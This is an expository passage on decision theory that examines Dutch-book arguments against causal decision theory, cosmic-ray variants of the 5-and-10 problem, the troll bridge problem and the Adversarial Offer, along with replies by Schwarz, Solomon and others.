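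Demski's bookmaker profits from this gap. While the agent is choosing a city, he offers her a side bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if she survives. She evaluates the bet as part of her choice, so she uses her causal expectation, values it at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, and takes it. Right after she acts, before she learns anything new, he offers her 0.5 in return for a promise to pay him 3 if she survives. She accepts because she now expects to die and never have to pay. If she dies, she has paid 1 and received 0.5. If she survives, the two payments of 3 cancel, so she loses 0.5 either way.

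Foreseeing the later offer doesn't prevent her loss. The bookmaker makes the offer whether or not she took the side bet, so the side bet still appears to add 0.5 to her payoff whatever else happens. An agent who follows EDT declines the side bet, accepts the later offer and ends up 0.5 ahead.

### Bets about the right-hand path

Alex Appel replied with the two-path cosmic-ray case. His agent's causal expectation for going right is −10 and her conditional expectation is about −1,010, a far bigger gap than in Damascus. He reasoned that the bookmaker has to get her to go right to profit from this gap. Suppose the bookmaker offers a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if she goes right and no ray has hit her. Going right is now worth about 12 − 10 − 1 = 1 to her, and going left is worth 0, so she takes the bet and goes right.

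The bookmaker then needs her to believe that a ray has hit her, so that she will sell her claim to the 12 units for almost nothing. But she went right because the bet made that the better path, so she has no reason to suspect a ray. She keeps the claim and almost certainly collects. The same method works in Death in Damascus because Death foresees the agent's choice whatever her reasons for it. Appel concluded that Demski had found a Dutch book for Death in Damascus but not for every case in which the two expectations differ.

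Demski answered that the bets could be too small to change her path. After an attempt that cost the agent money only if she went right, he proposed these two offers, with the chance of a ray at one in a million:

1. Before she chooses, she can pay a millionth of a unit for a ticket that pays 2 units if she goes right and a ray has hit her.
2. While she is choosing, she can accept a tenth of a millionth in return for paying 2 units in the same event.

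If she accepts both, the payments of 2 units cancel and she has lost 0.9 millionths of a unit.

The ticket is a good buy at these probabilities. If every ray sends her right, the ticket pays out one time in a million and is worth two millionths of a unit, twice its price. It would be worth less than its price if fewer than half of all rays sent her right. The later offer also looks good to an agent who is about to go left. Supposing she goes left, she can't end up on the right-hand path, so promising to pay 2 units there costs her nothing.

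However, an agent who follows EDT also accepts both offers, because she too reasons that if she goes left, she isn't on the right-hand path. Demski wanted to exploit the fact that a ray looks unlikely to a follower of CDT who imagines going right, but that fact doesn't affect her choices here. If the follower of CDT did plan to go right, she would refuse the later offer, because a one-in-a-million chance of paying 2 units is an expected loss of two millionths of a unit, twenty times what the bookmaker is offering. With these figures, the bets don't distinguish an agent who separates the two expectations from one who doesn't.

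The loss is also certain only if a ray cannot undo her acceptance of the later deal. Suppose she chooses to go left and accept the deal. If a ray changes only her direction, she still owes the 2 units. But if it replaces her whole choice with "go right and refuse the deal", she collects 2 units on her ticket.

An agent whose options are decisions avoids the loss if the ray affects only her body. When she decides to go left, she still has a one-in-a-million chance of ending up on the right with a ray, so the ticket is worth two millionths to her and she won't sell it for a tenth of a millionth. A ray is equally likely whichever path she decides on, so her causal and conditional expectations for each decision agree, and she satisfies Demski's requirement without learning to fear the right-hand path.

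### A certificate that CDT values at nothing

In *When is CDT Dutch bookable*, Demski asked readers which decision problems allow such bets. Demski published a much improved argument in 2020, which replaces the ticket with a certificate based on the difference between the two expectations. If the agent takes a particular act, the certificate pays her causal expectation for that act minus the utility she actually receives. If her conditional expectation is higher, the payment changes sign. The certificate pays nothing if she takes any other act. The bookmaker sells it for 2*d* just before she chooses and offers to buy it back for *d* while she is choosing.

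The agent's causal expectation for Appel's right-hand path is −10.001, including the one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 to a ray. The certificate therefore pays her 999.999 if she goes right with a ray, and costs her 0.001 if she goes right without one. Before choosing, she values it at about 0.001, so she would pay 0.0008 for it.

While she is choosing, the certificate is worthless if she goes left. If she goes right, she resets the probability of a ray to one in a million, as CDT requires, and the certificate's expected gain and loss cancel. Either way she prefers 0.0004 to the certificate, so she sells it back at half price. An agent who follows EDT would also sell it if she went left, but if she went right she would value it at about 999 and keep it, so the bookmaker can't be sure of beating her.

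One might defend the CDT agent by saying that between the two offers she learns what she is about to do. Demski replies that she makes no new observation, and that even if she did, a sensible agent wouldn't buy a bet if she was going to sell it at a loss whatever she learned.

Demski concedes more to the objection that a rational agent knows what she will do. If she is certain of her act, every other act has probability zero, and the argument shows only that her counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree about the act she takes. Defenders of CDT can accept that, since in Newcomb's problem they agree with defenders of EDT about how much taking both boxes pays and disagree only about taking one. But Demski thinks that real agents are seldom so certain, and that a decision theory should give good advice even to agents who don't already follow it.

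The size of the loss depends on how likely the act is. Before choosing, the agent values the certificate at the probability of the act times the gap between her expectations. The most the bookmaker can charge therefore shrinks with that probability, and at zero she won't pay anything. Demski has a weaker result for acts of probability zero. The bookmaker pays the agent to accept a bet on the act, then offers to cancel it for a fee. A CDT agent would rather take the act and pay the fee than take the act with the bet in place. But if she doesn't take the act, the bet is void and she keeps the bookmaker's payment, so he makes no profit.

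He also allows that an agent with limited time to think might reasonably tolerate small losses, and therefore keep a large gap in her expectations about acts she rarely takes. She rarely takes the right-hand path, so a gap of about 1,000 units there exposes her to a loss of at most a thousandth of a unit per certificate.

### Expectations that agree without one producing the other

Demski had doubts about the argument from the start. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, a post from January 2019, he observed that both theories make an agent's plans inconsistent over time, and asked why anyone should single out a kind of inconsistency that affects only CDT. He thought the argument might instead favour updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent follows the plan that looked best before she observed anything.

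In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he still held that the two expectations should agree, but no longer wanted the agent to calculate the causal one from the conditional one. His reason was the troll bridge problem, in which an EDT agent proves that crossing would lead to an explosion and so never crosses.

Suppose instead that the agent starts with a causal expectation of +10 for crossing, which a proof about crossing doesn't automatically change. It then considers what would happen if it could prove that crossing leads to −10. Its conditional expectation would fall, but its causal expectation could stay at +10. It would then still cross, and for a good reason, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. The step from "I can prove that crossing is bad" to "crossing is bad" therefore fails, and the agent never finds such a proof. Its conditional expectation also stays at +10, so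 the two expectations are equal, although they would have differed if it had found one.

Demski hopes to find constraints that make the two expectations converge as an agent learns, at least where it gets good feedback, without forcing them to be equal at every moment. He compares these constraints to the axioms of probability, which limit how someone's beliefs can fit together without determining the beliefs themselves. He admits that he hasn't worked out such a theory.

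The order of calculation matters for Eve too. If she starts with a causal expectation of about $100 for taking the $100, she takes it. Her record then comes to include many ordinary days on which she took the $100, and her conditional expectation rises to about $100. If she calculates her causal expectation from the conditional one at q = 0, both are −$900 and she takes the $1. Her two expectations for the $100 would agree in either case, so requiring them to agree doesn't determine which bill she should take.

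### Selling boxes to followers of CDT

The best-developed published argument of this kind uses a predictor instead of a cosmic ray. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes the Adversarial Offer, in which a seller offers two boxes at $1 each and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

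Whichever box he buys, it contains $3 with probability 0.25, so he loses 25 cents on average. Under EDT he buys nothing. Under CDT he reasons that the seller can have predicted at most one purchase, so at least one of the boxes is full. His probabilities that each box is full must then add up to at least 1, so he must give at least one box a probability of at least 0.5. He therefore values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it.

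Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this average loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. On Monday the seller offers, for 20 cents, not to show the buyer the boxes on Tuesday. The buyer knows that he would buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept his money by refusing on both days.

A seller who is right only 55% of the time can still profit by putting any amount between $2 and about $2.22 in the boxes. People are often this predictable, even when being predictable hurts them. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A buyer could choose by tossing a coin, but a seller who sees him do so could empty both boxes.

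They also test several modifications of CDT. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help, since none of the three options is ratifiable unless the buyer can randomise unpredictably. A buyer who follows the plan he would have committed to on Monday saves the 20 cents, but he still buys a box when Tuesday's offer is the only one he gets. They are more hopeful about a buyer who considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected value across them. He would refuse both boxes here and could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

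Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, answers that they apply CDT to the beliefs the buyer has before deliberating. Schwarz prefers a version in which the chosen option must look best at the moment of choice. Buying a box never meets this condition, because a buyer about to take one box expects it to be empty and would rather have the other. Schwarz thinks the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, he makes a profit on average and does better than a follower of EDT. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable, and Schwarz is less sure what to say.

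Solomon defends CDT in a similar case, the Frustrater, by allowing for aversion to risk. An agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that contain $100 between them. A predictor has put all $100 in the box he expects the agent to leave, or $50 in each if he expects her to take the envelope. Ordinary CDT always favours a box, since at least one has an expected value of $50 or more. But a risk-averse agent who squares her probabilities of reaching the better outcomes can value each box at only $31.25 and take the envelope.

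Under the same weighting, a buyer who gave each box an even chance of holding $3 would refuse the Adversarial Offer, since buying a box would be worth −1 + 3 × 0.25 = −$0.25 to him. But once he expected to refuse, he would think that both boxes were probably full and want to buy one, so risk aversion doesn't give him a stable reason to refuse.

The Adversarial Offer is a problem for CDT, but it doesn't support Eve's fear of taking the $100. FDT also recommends refusing the boxes, because the seller's prediction depends on the buyer's decision procedure. Whether a cosmic ray strikes doesn't depend on that procedure, so Fiona can refuse the boxes and still take the $100.

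### What a bookmaker could win from Carl and Eve

EDT is also open to Dutch books. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) starts from a puzzle in which a sleeper wakes just on Monday if a coin lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of a half or a third when she wakes. Conitzer constructs a variant in which an EDT agent loses money on either view. His argument assumes that she treats her act as evidence of what she would do on other wakings, including ones where her information is different but symmetrical.

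Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably earns less than CDT, and remarks that one can find a similar case for almost any pair of theories. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) examines the charge that EDT and CDT are inconsistent over time. It argues that, on the assumptions behind this charge, any theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar one. If so, a Dutch book against CDT is a weak reason to prefer EDT.

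Some defenders of CDT avoid a sure loss by using a rule that would also help Eve. Schwarz discusses a case by Arif Ahmed in which pressing a button costs you $1 if a reliable predictor foresaw it and wins you $1 if she didn't. You can then bet that her prediction was right, gaining $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. If you press the button and then bet, you lose $0.50 whatever she predicted. Schwarz finds that pressing may be a stable choice, but not pressing is also stable and leaves you $0.50 ahead, so he recommends choosing the best stable state. Eve would settle on the $100 if she followed this rule, but Carl takes the $100 without it when any ray leads to a check-up.

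In that version, Carl's separate expectations do make him slightly exploitable. Suppose he is certain that he will decide on the $100 and the chance of a ray is one in a million. His causal expectation for taking the $1 is about $1, and his conditional expectation is −$999. He takes the $1 only once in a million choices, so a certificate on that $1,000 gap is worth a tenth of a cent to him, and the bookmaker can't win more than that by selling him one. The bookmaker would have to sell Carl about 100,000 certificates before a single choice to cost him the $99 that Eve gives up every time.

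Eve gives up this money even without a bookmaker. At q = 0 she uses the same conditional expectations to bet and to choose, and they match her record, so there is no gap to exploit under Demski's certificate. This consistency doesn't excuse her choice of the $1, because Carl can be just as consistent and still take the $100. His causal and conditional expectations agree if he treats his decisions as his options and the ray affects only his hand. In the 2014 version, the ray corrupts the decision itself, so his expectations still differ and he remains slightly exposed to the bookmaker.
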